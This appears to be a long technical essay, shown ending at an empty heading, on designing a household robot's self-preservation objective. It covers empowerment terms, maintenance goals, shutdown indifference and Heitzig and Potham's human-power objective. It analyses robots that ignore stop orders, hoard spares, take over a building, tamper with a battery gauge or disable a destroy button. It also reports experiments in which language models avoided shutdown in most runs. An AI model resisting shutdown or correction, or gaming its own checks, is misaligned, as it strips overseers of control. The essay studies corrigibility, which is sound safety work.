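| Healthy | 6 | No | Yes |
| Cracked casing, all joints working | 6 | Yes | Yes |
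| One joint jammed | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| One joint wedged behind a wardrobe | 4 | No | Yes |
| Battery empty | 0 | No | No |
| Switched off by a person | 0 | No | No |

The crack might let in water and ruin the robot next month, but it leaves all 64 poses available today. The dungeon companion had the same problem with injuries that did not affect what a character could do. The term also gives its lowest score to both an empty battery and an order to stop, although the designer wants the robot to prevent the first and accept the second.

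Adding a damage sensor to the count does not reliably fix this, because empowerment rewards being able to change a reading, whatever the reading is. Suppose the sensor has four levels, from intact to wrecked. An intact robot could reach all four by damaging itself, while a wrecked one can only stay at the last, so the robot has a reason to avoid permanent damage. But a robot with a good repair kit could reach all four levels from any of them, and the term would no longer favour being intact.

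### Switching off still scores zero

Confining the term to the robot's body makes the robot more willing to stop. If being able to stop it is worth one of the person's 5 bits, obeying an order to stop scores 5 + 0 = 5.0 and ignoring it scores 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. This robot obeys with or without a stockpile, whereas the unrestricted robot ignored the order once it had one.

The body term still counts against obeying, because a robot without power has only one pose. The robot ignores the order if the person loses less than 0.6 bits as a result. Long-range planning strengthens the incentive to disobey when the order is permanent. At γ = 0.99, staying on is worth 0.1 × 600 = 60, while the loss of one bit for 50 steps is only about 39.5.

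This incentive also affects where a robot goes. In Salge and Polani's simulation, the robot's control over its own position falls to zero within the shutdown distance of the person. The program predicts the person's next three steps from 2,000 random paths, so the robot's control also drops just outside that distance, where the person might step closer.

If joint sensors replaced the position sensor, the zero would remain but most other differences would disappear. The robot can take all 64 poses wherever its arms have room, so open floor would score 6 bits everywhere except around the person. The person would then be the main thing for the robot to avoid.

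If there is a 10% chance that the person will come close enough to turn the robot off, staying put scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 bits on average and backing away scores 6. After weighting, the difference is 0.06 bits, more than the 0.046 bits a person loses when their possible outcomes fall from 32 to 31.

Human-to-robot transfer empowerment, by contrast, is slightly higher in the simulation in a ring at the shutdown distance, where the person can stop the robot or leave it running by stepping forward or back. Salge and Polani explain that control over the robot's position is a limited resource, so the robot loses whatever control the person gains. Including transfer empowerment in the objective would give the robot a reason to stay where the person can stop it, but the designer would have to weigh this against the body term.

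### The companion's trust assumption

The dungeon companion avoided the player's line of fire for the same reason, until Guckelsberger and colleagues added their trust assumption. For each move the player might make, the program compares the companion's empowerment just before and just after it. If the move has more than a set probability, τ, of reducing the companion's empowerment to zero, the program leaves it out of the forecast. The forecast still includes enemies' attacks, because the comparison covers only the player's move.

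Under the same assumption, the robot in the building would stop avoiding the person. It would predict that nobody was going to switch it off, so standing near the person would score 6 bits, the same as standing anywhere else. The body term would not favor moving away even when someone reached for the switch.

The cost is that the robot does not prepare for a stop. It may be carrying hot soup when the power goes off.

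The assumption also excludes too much. Salge and Polani recommend it partly because the robot would no longer guard against malevolent or negligent people. But in a warehouse, a careless forklift driver may be the greatest danger to the robot, and a self-preservation term should make the robot move out of the way.

In another respect, the assumption excludes too little, because it covers only moves that reduce the score to zero. Locking one joint reduces the score from 6 bits to 4, so the assumption doesn't exclude it. The robot would therefore avoid a person who might lock a joint but not one who might switch it off. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest adjusting the predicted likelihood of each move according to how it changes empowerment. That would cover partial losses, but it would also make the robot's predictions about people more optimistic.

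### Leaving ordered stops out of the score

A narrower rule would exclude only stops that an authorised person orders through the proper switch, so the robot would still get out of the forklift's way. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses "ignorance" for designs in which an agent behaves as if an event such as shutdown were certain not to happen.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a related property, safe interruptibility, for agents that learn by trial and error. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it as learning, despite interruptions, the behaviour that would earn the most if nobody interrupted the agent again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. Some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, have this property, while others need modification.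 A robot that calculates E_R from a model doesn't get the property from its learning method, so the designer has to write the exclusion into the calculation.

Another approach, utility indifference, compensates the robot for stopping. The compensation should equal the score the robot would have had if it had kept running, which is 6 bits for a healthy robot and 4 for one with a jammed joint. If every ordered stop scored 6 bits, the robot with the jammed joint would gain 2 bits by stopping and would have a reason to provoke a stop order.

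*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a flaw in a simple version, which gives the agent whatever reward it expects once it has reached the stop button. The agent then loses nothing by stopping there, but it may still do better by avoiding the button, for example if it can use the button's parts for something else. Counting only the robot's body helps because the button's parts add no poses to the count unless they can serve as spares.

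*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a more general method. The agent can refuse any request to stop without penalty, but the method scores every action as if the agent had refused and adds a small bonus for accepting. In one example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it could first detour to a button that blocks such requests. The detour would only waste time, since the agent can already refuse without penalty, so it goes straight ahead. If asked to stop, it does, because the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. In Hudson's grid-world tests, the method produced agents that accepted requests to stop where ordinary training did not.

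Hudson's guarantee covers only goals that do not themselves reward the robot for keeping them. Whether E_R qualifies depends on how the designer models a stop. If a stop gives the robot a new goal of standing still, all 64 poses remain available and E_R stays at 6 bits, because empowerment measures what the robot could do, regardless of what it chooses. If the designer models a loss of power as a change of goal, E_R rewards avoiding that change. A button that pauses the robot but leaves its motors powered is therefore much easier to reconcile with a body term than a button that destroys the robot.

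Making the robot indifferent to being stopped creates other problems. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that an agent with utility indifference has no incentive to preserve equipment it needs only for shutdown, or to avoid building other agents that will not stop. In the building, the robot might leave a broken stop switch unrepaired, or program a cleaning machine that ignores the switch. A variant called causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare for a stop, so it might put the soup down first, but no reason to keep the person properly informed. The human term would have to supply the missing reasons.

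An agent can also avoid being stopped by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt therefore add a separate condition, caution, which requires that people can always shut the agent down without suffering harm. A robot that is the only thing holding up a ladder fails this condition even if it is indifferent to its own shutdown.

A broader proposal makes the agent neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses coin-collecting agents that Cullen and colleagues trained this way in small grid worlds. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent tends to press it and collect more coins, while a neutral agent chooses the short and long games equally often, however many coins the long one offers. Thorstad objects that this wastes useful work. The problem could be worse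 for a household robot, because running out of battery also shortens its running time, and a neutral robot would have no reason to recharge in order to run longer.

Excluding only ordered stops is the better repair because it keeps the robot's reason to recharge. However, the robot's task can still give it reasons to resist. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs, although the experimenters had given them no self-empowerment term. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 and to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by also telling them how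 to shut down. For a robot too, an order to stop should clearly take priority over its task.

### What the body leaves out

A robot can have all its joints working while its map of the building is corrupt, its radio is broken and a thief is copying its owner's records. The body term is still 6 bits. If the robot's job is to call an ambulance when the person falls, losing the radio matters more than losing a joint, but the body term gives the robot a reason to protect only the joint.

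The body term also gives the robot no reason to look after its tools, whether the one screwdriver it uses every day or equipment for a rare emergency. Only the human term or the robot's assigned task can give it a reason to do so.

The designer could add some of these things to the count, but that would reward the robot for acquiring more of them. If the count included the state of every device the robot could switch over the network, twenty remote switches would add 20 bits, and Takeover would again be the best plan at a weight of 0.1.

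Maintaining a body also requires things from outside it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* notes that an agent's sensors and actuators are part of the environment, and that an agent may need to acquire a resource just to keep seeing clearly. The robot in the building needs electricity, grease and somewhere dry to stand. Once a joint has jammed, a replacement motor is worth 2 bits, as much as two door locks were to the unrestricted robot.

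If the only suitable motor is in the person's wheelchair, the body term adds 0.2 to the score for taking the motor. The person would lose far more than 0.2 bits, so the robot leaves the wheelchair alone, as long as its estimate of E_H includes what the person can do with the wheelchair.

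## Replacing the term with explicit maintenance goals

A robot rewarded for the number of poses it can reach can still increase its reward by acquiring a spare motor. A designer who knows what the robot needs can replace that reward with maintenance goals: keep enough charge to return to the dock, keep the motors below 60 °C, and keep one lifting tool in the hall cupboard. Each goal states a condition for the robot to keep true and gives no credit for exceeding it.

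*Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) contrasts maintenance goals with achievement goals, which an agent drops once reached. A Mars rover that has finished an experiment can drop that goal, but wherever it drives, it should still have enough charge to return to base. A quantity to maximise, such as E_R, has no state that satisfies it, so a robot with 24 bits would still score higher with 25.

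At night in the building, a robot on its dock already meets all its maintenance goals. Dock and Stockpile therefore tie at the person's 5 bits, while Takeover scores 4. Any small penalty for effort then keeps the robot on its dock.

### Four ways to write the same goal

Suppose the battery holds 100 units and the robot uses one per step, whether it moves or not. Let b be the battery's charge and d the number of steps to the charger.

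The simplest form is a trigger rule:

if b ≤ 25, go to the charger and stay until b = 100.

The robot doesn't compare plans or add up a score, so the rule gives it no reason to look for spare batteries or anything else that might help.

A homeostatic penalty instead lowers the robot's score as a quantity x moves away from a target x*, in either direction:

−w(x − x*)².

The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, an essay by the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas, recommends homeostatic goals because they have a best zone instead of allowing endless improvement. With a target of 80 units, the deviation is largest when the battery is empty, at 80 units, and its square is 6,400. A weight of 0.0000625 would therefore limit the person's loss in a single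 choice to 0.4 bits, as the cap did. Dropping from 80 units to 60 would add 0.025 to the robot's penalty, and dropping from 20 to zero would add 0.175, so the same 20 units matter seven times as much when the battery is low.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) trains simulated agents with this kind of penalty. One agent can fetch food and either eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot reach it. Energy falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 per meal, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. An agent that started at its target of zero and quickly ate eleven meals would end the episode by overeating.

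A penalty has the same two weaknesses as the battery-adjusted empowerment term. A greedy robot can still be stranded 20 steps from its charger, and one that plans far ahead still gains from a charger in every room. A target band removes most of that gain, because a robot that incurs no penalty between 30 and 100 units has no reason to keep topping up.

The designer can also put the condition into the planner as a constraint:

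choose the best plan for the person and the task, among plans that keep b ≥ 5 at every step.

The planner then discards plans that break the condition and doesn't score plans higher for leaving extra charge. But it has to check enough steps ahead to cover the trip to the charger. A planner that checked only the next three steps would accept a plan that left the robot 20 steps from the charger with 8 units of charge.

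The fourth form avoids long-range planning by including the way home in the condition itself. Define

h = b − d − 5,

the charge the robot would have to spare if it left for the charger now and kept 5 units in reserve. The situations with h ≥ 0 form a safe set, and the set is invariant if a robot that starts inside it never leaves. Engineers enforce this with a control barrier function, which limits how fast h may fall as it approaches zero. In continuous time the condition is dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α(h) grows with h and is zero at h = 0. In discrete steps, it can be

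h(next) ≥ (1 − α)·h(now), with α between 0 and 1.

Each step towards the charger leaves h unchanged, because b and d both fall by one. Working on the spot lowers h by one, and walking away lowers it by two. With α = 0.1, the robot may walk away only while h is at least 20 and work on the spot only while h is at least 10. If it is working 20 steps from the charger, it turns back with 34 units and arrives with 14. With α = 1, it works until h reaches zero, turns back with 25 units and arrives with 5.

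### When the charger moves

At 20 steps, the trigger rule and the safe set with α = 1 produce the same result. The robot leaves with 25 units and arrives with 5. But the trigger is fixed at 25 units, so from 26 steps away the robot would stop one step short, while the safe set would have sent it back with 31 units.

If a cleaner moves the charger 10 steps further along the corridor without telling the robot, then under either rule the robot reaches the old place with 5 units left and stops halfway to the new one. If it learns of the move in time, it turns back at 35 units under the safe-set rule, but still waits until 25 under the trigger rule.

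A closed door can defeat both rules even when the robot is told about it at once. If the robot has 30 units left when the door closes and the shortest way round takes 32 steps, it cannot reach the charger. The designer could add a reserve for the longest likely detour. Raising the trigger from 25 to 40 units would cover 15 extra steps and still leave 5 units on arrival, provided the robot has been told about the door by the time it sets off. It would also cut the robot's working time at the site from 55 steps per charge to 40, about 27%. The list also needs to specify what the robot does when the goal still cannot be met, such as stopping clear of the stairs and calling the person.

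The distinction between reactive and proactive maintenance goals comes from work on belief-desire-intention agents, programs that choose plans from a library according to their beliefs and goals. A reactive goal makes the agent act once the condition has failed, while a proactive one makes it act when it predicts a failure. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, and Duff, Thangarajah and Harland (2014), in *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents*, developed the proactive kind. A battery trigger at 25 units is reactive, but it makes the robot act before the battery is empty, so a designer can get some of the benefit of prediction by raising the threshold.

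Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith go further by estimating what each of the agent's plans will consume and updating the estimates as it works. The agent can suspend or abandon a task that would break a maintenance goal. It can also find that doing all of its tasks would break the goal but doing only some of them would not. For example, a robot that has 60 units of charge and needs 25 to get home cannot both dust the upper floor for 30 units and water the plants for 20, but it can do either. They assume that the agent's beliefs are generally true and do not address incomplete information about the future, so their method does not handle a charger that has moved without warning.

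### Seven robots that kept themselves charged

The best physical evidence for maintenance goals comes from Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, who wanted robots to carry on with a task for much longer than one battery charge lasts. At every moment, their controller takes the motor command û that the task calls for and finds the closest command u that keeps the battery's energy E within a set range:

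minimise ‖u − û‖², subject to E_min ≤ E ≤ E_chg.

The barrier function is h = (E_chg − E)(E − E_min), which is positive when the battery's energy E is between E_min and E_chg and zero at either limit. A motor command affects the battery indirectly, by changing the robot's position, which determines whether the battery charges or drains. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore add a second barrier that limits how quickly the first can fall. The result is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve repeatedly while the robot moves.

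Checking one moment at a time could let a robot leave the charger after a brief top-up and soon have to return. An added condition pushes the energy E up to E_chg, using the squared distance (E_chg − E)², the same form as a homeostatic penalty. Its weight is higher while the robot is charging, so the robot finishes charging before it leaves. In a simulation of a solar-powered robot exploring an area with moving patches of light, this condition reduced the total deviation from the task's commands because the robot made fewer trips to recharge.

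The physical test used seven small wheeled robots on the Robotarium, a research testbed that people can operate remotely. The robots had to spread out and watch an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, with wireless charging stations along one edge. The measured charge of all seven stayed within the range throughout the experiment. The robots covered the area less well than they would have with unlimited energy, and coverage improved when none of them had to charge.

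This controller gives a robot no reason to hoard, because it departs from the task only as far as the energy range requires and does not reward the robot for having a spare battery. The guarantee depends on the energy model, which Notomista and Egerstedt made pessimistic by assuming the fastest rate of drain. It also depends on a known map of where the robot can charge. In their formula, the motor command affects the energy condition only through the slope of that map. Where the map is flat, no command changes the condition, so the designer of a household robot would need a map that slopes towards the charger from every room and leads the robot around walls. A newly closed door would make the slope wrong. The experiment included no such doors and no people whose options the robots might reduce.

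### Whether learning agents respect a target

Notomista and Egerstedt wrote the condition into the controller. An agent that has to learn the condition from rewards may do much worse. Pihlakas (2024) found this in a set of small grid worlds in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*. In one test, the agent collects food. In another, it loses points when it has eaten too little or too much. A third adds drink, with its own limits, and a fourth makes food grow back slowly if the agent takes too much at once.

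Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three types of neural network. Every combination had 100 trials, with about a million training steps in each, followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps. The language model GPT-4o mini had a single trial per test. For comparison, Pihlakas added an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The scores below are averages from tests in which the layout changed between episodes, and the ranges cover the three network types.

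| Test | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.86 to 19.88 | 4.47 to 9.46 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −92.33 to −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −184.37 to −182.10 | −184.61 to −184.48 | −184.56 to −184.54 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
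| Food that regrows | 9.04 | 1.03 to 1.91 | 1.11 to 4.67 | 0.20 to 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini collected food almost perfectly when there was no limit, so an inability to find food does not explain their failure with limits. The A2C result is less informative because its agents barely collected food even without a limit. Keeping the layout fixed helped only slightly, and the best learned score with food limits was still −72.91. Pihlakas also reports cases in which DQN did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%, a failure rate that would matter in a robot that lives with someone for years.

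Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and gave language models only the numbers. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 10 runs of 100 steps per model on each benchmark. At every step the model chose how much to consume. Its level then rose by that amount and changed by a random whole number from −5 to 3, so without consumption it fell by one unit per step on average. The model earned one point per unit consumed and had no penalty within 10 units of the target. Outside that range, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance from the target, so consuming one more unit to go from 10 units above the target to 11 earned one point but brought a 110-point penalty.

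Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that both models largely succeeded at maintaining one level, but repeatedly drove one level far above its target when they had two independent levels to maintain. One model increased its consumption at every step. In some runs a model neglected one of the levels and let it drift. The models could not lower a level directly, so after overshooting they needed to consume nothing and wait, which they managed with one level but often not with two.

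Reading the logs step by step revealed these failures. Some runs went well to the end, but in many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then went wrong and usually did not recover. The history still fitted easily within the model's memory. One proposed explanation is that the model increasingly copies its own recent actions, so a few large numbers lead to more large numbers.

Both models are old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that more recent language-model agents keep pursuing a goal, such as maximising the profits of a fictional hedge fund, even when pressured to abandon it. But when given a history in which a weaker agent had drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift. The effect varied greatly between the trading simulation and one set in an emergency room. Copying a bad history may remain a problem in newer models, although these tests did not involve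 keeping a level within limits.

The contrast with hand-written rules is a reason to compute the condition in ordinary code. A language model could still plan the robot's day while a separate program monitored the battery and overrode the plan when h reached zero.

### A goal that ends when the person says so

An empowerment term counts against being switched off unless the designer adds an exclusion or compensation. A maintenance goal needs only a condition on when it applies:

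while in service, keep h ≥ 0.

When an authorised person orders the robot to stop, the robot is no longer in service and its maintenance goal lapses. If being able to stop the robot is worth one bit to the person, obeying scores 5 and ignoring the order scores 4, and the lapsed goal adds nothing to either score. The robot would obey even if the order were worth only a hundredth of a bit, whereas the robot that counts its poses ignores any order worth less than 0.6 bits. Long-range planning doesn't change this, because the lapsed goal adds nothing at later steps either.

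Researchers have already described goals that include the conditions for ending them. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* writes a maintenance goal as M(x, m, s, f), where x is the agent, m the condition to maintain, and s and f the conditions under which the goal ends in success or failure. A stop order could be part of s. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) also specifies how an agent should suspend a goal and resume it later. That would suit a pause, after which the robot must resume monitoring its battery.

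A maintenance goal needs an end point. A goal to keep the charge above 5 units at all times would give the robot a reason to resist storage in a cupboard, where its battery would slowly run down.

A homeostatic penalty creates a different problem if it stops applying when the robot is out of service. Its value is never above zero, so being out of service is at least as good for the robot as being in service. At 60 units, with the weight and target used earlier, the robot would gain 0.025 by being switched off. If the person lost less than 0.025 bits by being annoyed into switching it off, the robot would have a reason to annoy them. A target band makes the gain zero in normal operation. Trigger rules and constraints avoid the problem because they add nothing to the score.

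The designer should also decide when each goal ends. The battery goal can end immediately, but goals that protect the person, such as keeping hot soup level or a ladder steady, should last until the person is safe.

### When the battery outranks the person

Caps and small weights limit how much the robot can take from the person for its own sake, but a hard constraint does not. A planner that must keep b ≥ 5 rejects every plan that breaks this condition, however much the plan would help the person. If a burst pipe left the person trapped 20 steps from the charger, a robot beside them with 25 units of charge would leave to recharge. If the door to the charger were locked, the robot would have reason to break it down rather than stop in the corridor.

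Notomista and Egerstedt's controller has this order of priority. It can relax the condition for a full recharge, for a penalty, but not the limits on the energy range. This made sense for robots whose only job was to watch an empty testbed. In the grid-world paper, Pihlakas suggests treating many safety goals as soft constraints. An agent can trade these off at first, but their importance rises steeply as the deviation grows.

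For a household robot, the penalty also needs a cap. The designer could set it at 0.02 bits for each unit the robot falls short of its 5-unit reserve, up to a total of 0.1 bits. The robot would then give up the whole reserve if doing so increased the person's empowerment by more than 0.1 bits. It would not break down the door if the damage reduced the person's empowerment by more than 0.1 bits, provided its estimate of E_H included the damage.

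### Making sure for ever

The certainty argument about the capped robot also applies to a maintenance goal if the robot maximises the probability of meeting it. For example, if people sometimes unplug the charger, the robot has a reason to keep them away from it.

A probability threshold gives the robot no reason to exceed it, but how demanding the threshold is depends heavily on the period it covers. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day. If it must be at least 99% sure of reaching its charger on each trip, a modest battery reserve is enough. If it must be 99% sure of never failing in a whole year, the risk per trip can be only about 1 in 73,000, which might well require backup batteries and a second charger. A goal with no time limit would require the risk per trip to keep shrinking. A designer should therefore give the goal a short period, such as the current trip, and accept that the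 robot will sometimes need rescuing.

If a planner's condition refers to the number on the battery gauge, the planner can satisfy it more easily by tampering with the gauge than by recharging. Writing 100 into the gauge's memory takes no steps, while reaching the charger takes 20. A robot following the trigger rule has no reason to tamper, because it isn't searching for ways to change the reading. A planner needs a condition on the battery's predicted actual charge, and a gauge it cannot write to. A second estimate, based on the distance travelled since the last recharge, would help expose a false reading. The language models in *BioBlue* could change their levels only by consuming, so the study did not test for tampering.

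Maintenance goals can also conflict. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an agent moves through a landscape where each resource is concentrated in a different area. It sees only the nine cells around it, and it has an internal level and a target for each resource. If it stays where one resource is plentiful, its other levels fall, so it has to keep moving between areas.

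Adding up penalties can produce the wrong compromise. Suppose a designer wants the robot to stay near both its charger and the person, which are 20 steps apart, and penalises the square of each distance. The total penalty is 400 at either end but 200 halfway, so the robot stands in the middle, where it can neither charge nor help. It should alternate between the two. Trigger rules can achieve this if the robot completes one job before starting the next. But if the robot enters the charging room when its battery is low and leaves when its motor is hot, it may go back and forth until the battery is empty. The designer therefore needs to rank the goals as well as list them.

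### What a list leaves out

Empowerment can respond to dangers that nobody anticipated, such as the tight passage that the person-following robot would not enter. Over a long enough horizon, it would also favour places with several routes back to the charger, even if nobody had written a goal about doors. If a robot had only a battery goal and a temperature goal, neither would keep it from rolling into a pit while it was cool and fully charged.

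The hand-written agent in the grid worlds had the same limitation. It scored by far the best with food and drink limits, but where food grew back slowly it scored 0.64, while an agent that moved at random scored 9.04. Pihlakas explains that the hand-written agent's rules did not adequately cover sustainability. The random agent was slow to find the food, so the food had time to spread across the map.

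Lists of maintenance goals also go out of date. If a repair shop fits heavier wheels that use two units per step, a robot that turns back at 25 units can travel only 12 of the 20 steps home. A rule that used the measured rate of consumption would adapt, but a designer would have to think of including it. The capped empowerment term needs updating too, since a new camera or a different horizon changes the right level for the cap.

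People can inspect a list of explicit maintenance goals. An owner can read that the robot keeps one lifting tool and one spare battery for emergencies, and can object to either. The robot has no reason to bring two desk lamps instead, as a robot with a higher cap on its empowerment term might. A technician can test the robot by putting it 20 steps from its charger with 26 units of charge and seeing whether it turns back one step later. If the robot has an empowerment term instead, the technician needs a good model of the building to calculate whether it will try to get the building's keys, and has to repeat the calculation whenever the building changes.

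This advantage shrinks as the list grows. Ten goals make 45 pairs that might conflict, and a technician who has checked each goal separately may still miss the conflict that sends the robot in and out of the charging room. For a home robot, a short list is probably still the better choice, because a missing entry usually leaves the robot stranded where somebody can carry it back to its dock. An unforeseen danger is much more serious for a rover on Mars, where nobody can retrieve it.

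A designer could also use empowerment to write the list of maintenance goals without including empowerment in the robot's objective. A program could calculate the robot's empowerment in thousands of situations in a simulation of the building and mark those where it drops sharply, such as the edge of the stairs or a room whose door closes by itself. The designer would then choose which of these to add to the list. Being switched off by the person would be among the sharpest drops, and the designer could leave it out.

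## Removing the term and relying on human empowerment

A list of maintenance goals covers only the needs its author foresaw. A designer could instead remove the self-empowerment term without writing a list, leaving the robot with the single aim of keeping people's options open. Such a robot should still recharge, because it could do less to help people if its battery ran out.

### A scratch against every robot on Earth

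Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment, measured over a long enough period, would make their other two quantities unnecessary. People build robots to widen their own options, so a robot that keeps itself working preserves those options. A separate term for the robot's empowerment would then be only a short-term substitute for long-term human empowerment.

Their example of a choice between scratching one person and losing every robot shows how the trade-off would arise. Without robots, people would have no machines to carry out their instructions and protect them from harm, and rebuilding the robots would take work that could have gone elsewhere. A robot that counted these losses would accept the scratch, without a designer having to decide how many scratches to accept to save a robot.

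The result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose the scratch reduces the person's empowerment by 0.01 bits an hour, and the loss of all robots reduces it by 0.5 bits an hour, starting in 24 hours, when the person next needs a robot. Over 24 hours, the person loses 0.24 bit-hours from the scratch and nothing from the loss of the robots, so the robot spares the person the scratch. Over 25 hours, the losses are 0.25 and 0.5 bit-hours, so the robot saves the robots instead.

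The dungeon companion shows why designers add a separate self-empowerment term. Guckelsberger and colleagues list the companion's survival among its duties so that it can support the player over the long run. But their measure covers only two moves, too few to include most of that support, so they gave the companion's empowerment its own weight.

The conjecture also requires a good model of the person. The robot has to recognise people, know what they can do and perceive, and predict how its own condition will affect them much later. Salge and Polani also point out that the usual empowerment calculation fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so the person in the forecast cannot wait to see what the robot brings before deciding what to do next. Much of a robot's usefulness lies in such exchanges. They offer the conjecture as a hypothesis and did not simulate it.

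### An objective that counts only people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a full objective that leaves out the robot's own power, and they reworked it in 2026. The 2026 version starts with every goal a person might have, without estimating which one the person actually has. For each goal, the capability C is 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise

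C = γ_h × (expected C one step later).

At γ_h = 0.99, a goal the person is sure to reach in ten steps counts as about 0.90. The expectation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so a very long menu can give a person less power than a short one.

The next step combines the goals into one person's power, in bits:

I = log2 (sum of C^ζ over all goals).

Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1 and favour 2, which rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in total, has log2(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

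The objective then adds up people in a way that protects the weakest:

P = −log2 (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people).

With ξ = 1, two residents with 5 bits each give P = 4. If one of them drops to 4 bits, no finite gain for the other can bring P back to 4. Long-term power, L, combines P over future steps in a similar way, so several good moments can't make up for a very bad one.

A robot that stays in working order for its owner's sake needs to count other people's empowerment too. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in small grid worlds to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The assistants could move boxes that blocked people's paths. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained ones reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27–96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.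 More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and how often the bystander lost empowerment depended strongly on the assistant's objective. In the building, a robot that counted only its owner's empowerment could take spare batteries from a neighbour's shelf without counting the neighbour's loss.

In the last step, soft maximisation, the robot picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r·Q), where Q is the long-term human power it expects after that action. Heitzig and Potham avoid strict maximisation because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a strict maximiser could drive those to undesirable extremes.

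A drawback of soft choice is that the robot picks tied plans equally often and sometimes picks a worse one. With β_r = 5, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely. If Dock and Stockpile tie and Takeover is one bit worse, the robot picks Dock and Stockpile on about 49% of nights each, and Takeover on one night in 65. A small penalty for effort would keep a strict maximiser on its dock, but a penalty of 0.01 bits makes this robot only 3.5% more likely to choose Dock than Stockpile.

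### A key, a door and five training runs

The 2025 paper tests the objective in one small gridworld. The person's goal is a green square behind a locked door that the person cannot open. The robot doesn't know this goal and treats every open cell as a possible one.

The training had two phases. The program first learned a model of how a person would pursue each possible goal, then used that model to calculate the person's power while the robot learned what to do. Heitzig and Potham set γ_h and γ_r to 0.99, ζ to 2 and ξ to 1, and raised β_r to 5 during training. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside to let the person through.

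Moving aside is the most interesting step, because unlocking the door would not have helped if the robot had then blocked the doorway. However, the experiment tests assistance and provides little evidence about whether a robot would limit its self-preservation, because this robot had no battery to run down, no off switch and no spare equipment to collect.

### Pausing and destroying the robot

Heitzig and Potham analysed switching the robot off in a separate example. A person can attain y goals with the robot's help and x without it. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Enabling the pause button adds one attainable goal, and enabling both buttons adds two. The robot assumes that, at each step, the person will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

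If ξ and η, the weight on bad moments, are both 1, the objective assigns each moment a penalty of 1 divided by the number of attainable goals. Leaving the pause button on is then better than disabling both buttons when

(1 − γp)/(y + 1) + γp/(x + 1) < 1/y.

With y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, this holds for p below about 1/11, which matches the numerical result in the 2026 paper. The robot gives the person the extra option as long as it expects to spend less than about 9% of its time paused.

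Destruction is permanent, so the robot is much stricter about the destroy button. With the same numbers and p at 5%, it enables that button only if q is below about 1 in 1,200 per step. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot disables the destroy button for most parameter values. It leaves the pause button on unless pausing or destruction is too likely, or its help matters too much.

The units affect the last condition. The 2026 paper describes x and y as bits, but its formulas treat them as numbers of goals, as the 2025 paper did openly. Going from 90 goals to 100 is a gain of only 0.15 bits. If the robot's help is worth d bits and the pause button adds one bit, the condition becomes

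γp × (2^d − 1) < 1.

At d = 1 the robot always leaves the pause button on. At d = 4 it leaves the button on only if p is below about 7%, and at d = 10 only if p is below 0.1%. A robot that people depend on for nearly everything would therefore hardly ever let them pause it.

The robot would also commit to a policy in advance, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. But it would commit to the policy it would have chosen anyway, so people would know beforehand that it would block the destroy button.

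The robot would also ask for confirmation of some orders. If a person makes mistakes 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99, it asks once before acting. A designer could use the same idea to make a destroy button acceptable to the robot. If people press the button only by accident, on 1 step in 100, requiring a second press reduces accidental activations to 1 in 10,000, well below the threshold of 1 in 1,200.

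### The robot's estimate of its own usefulness

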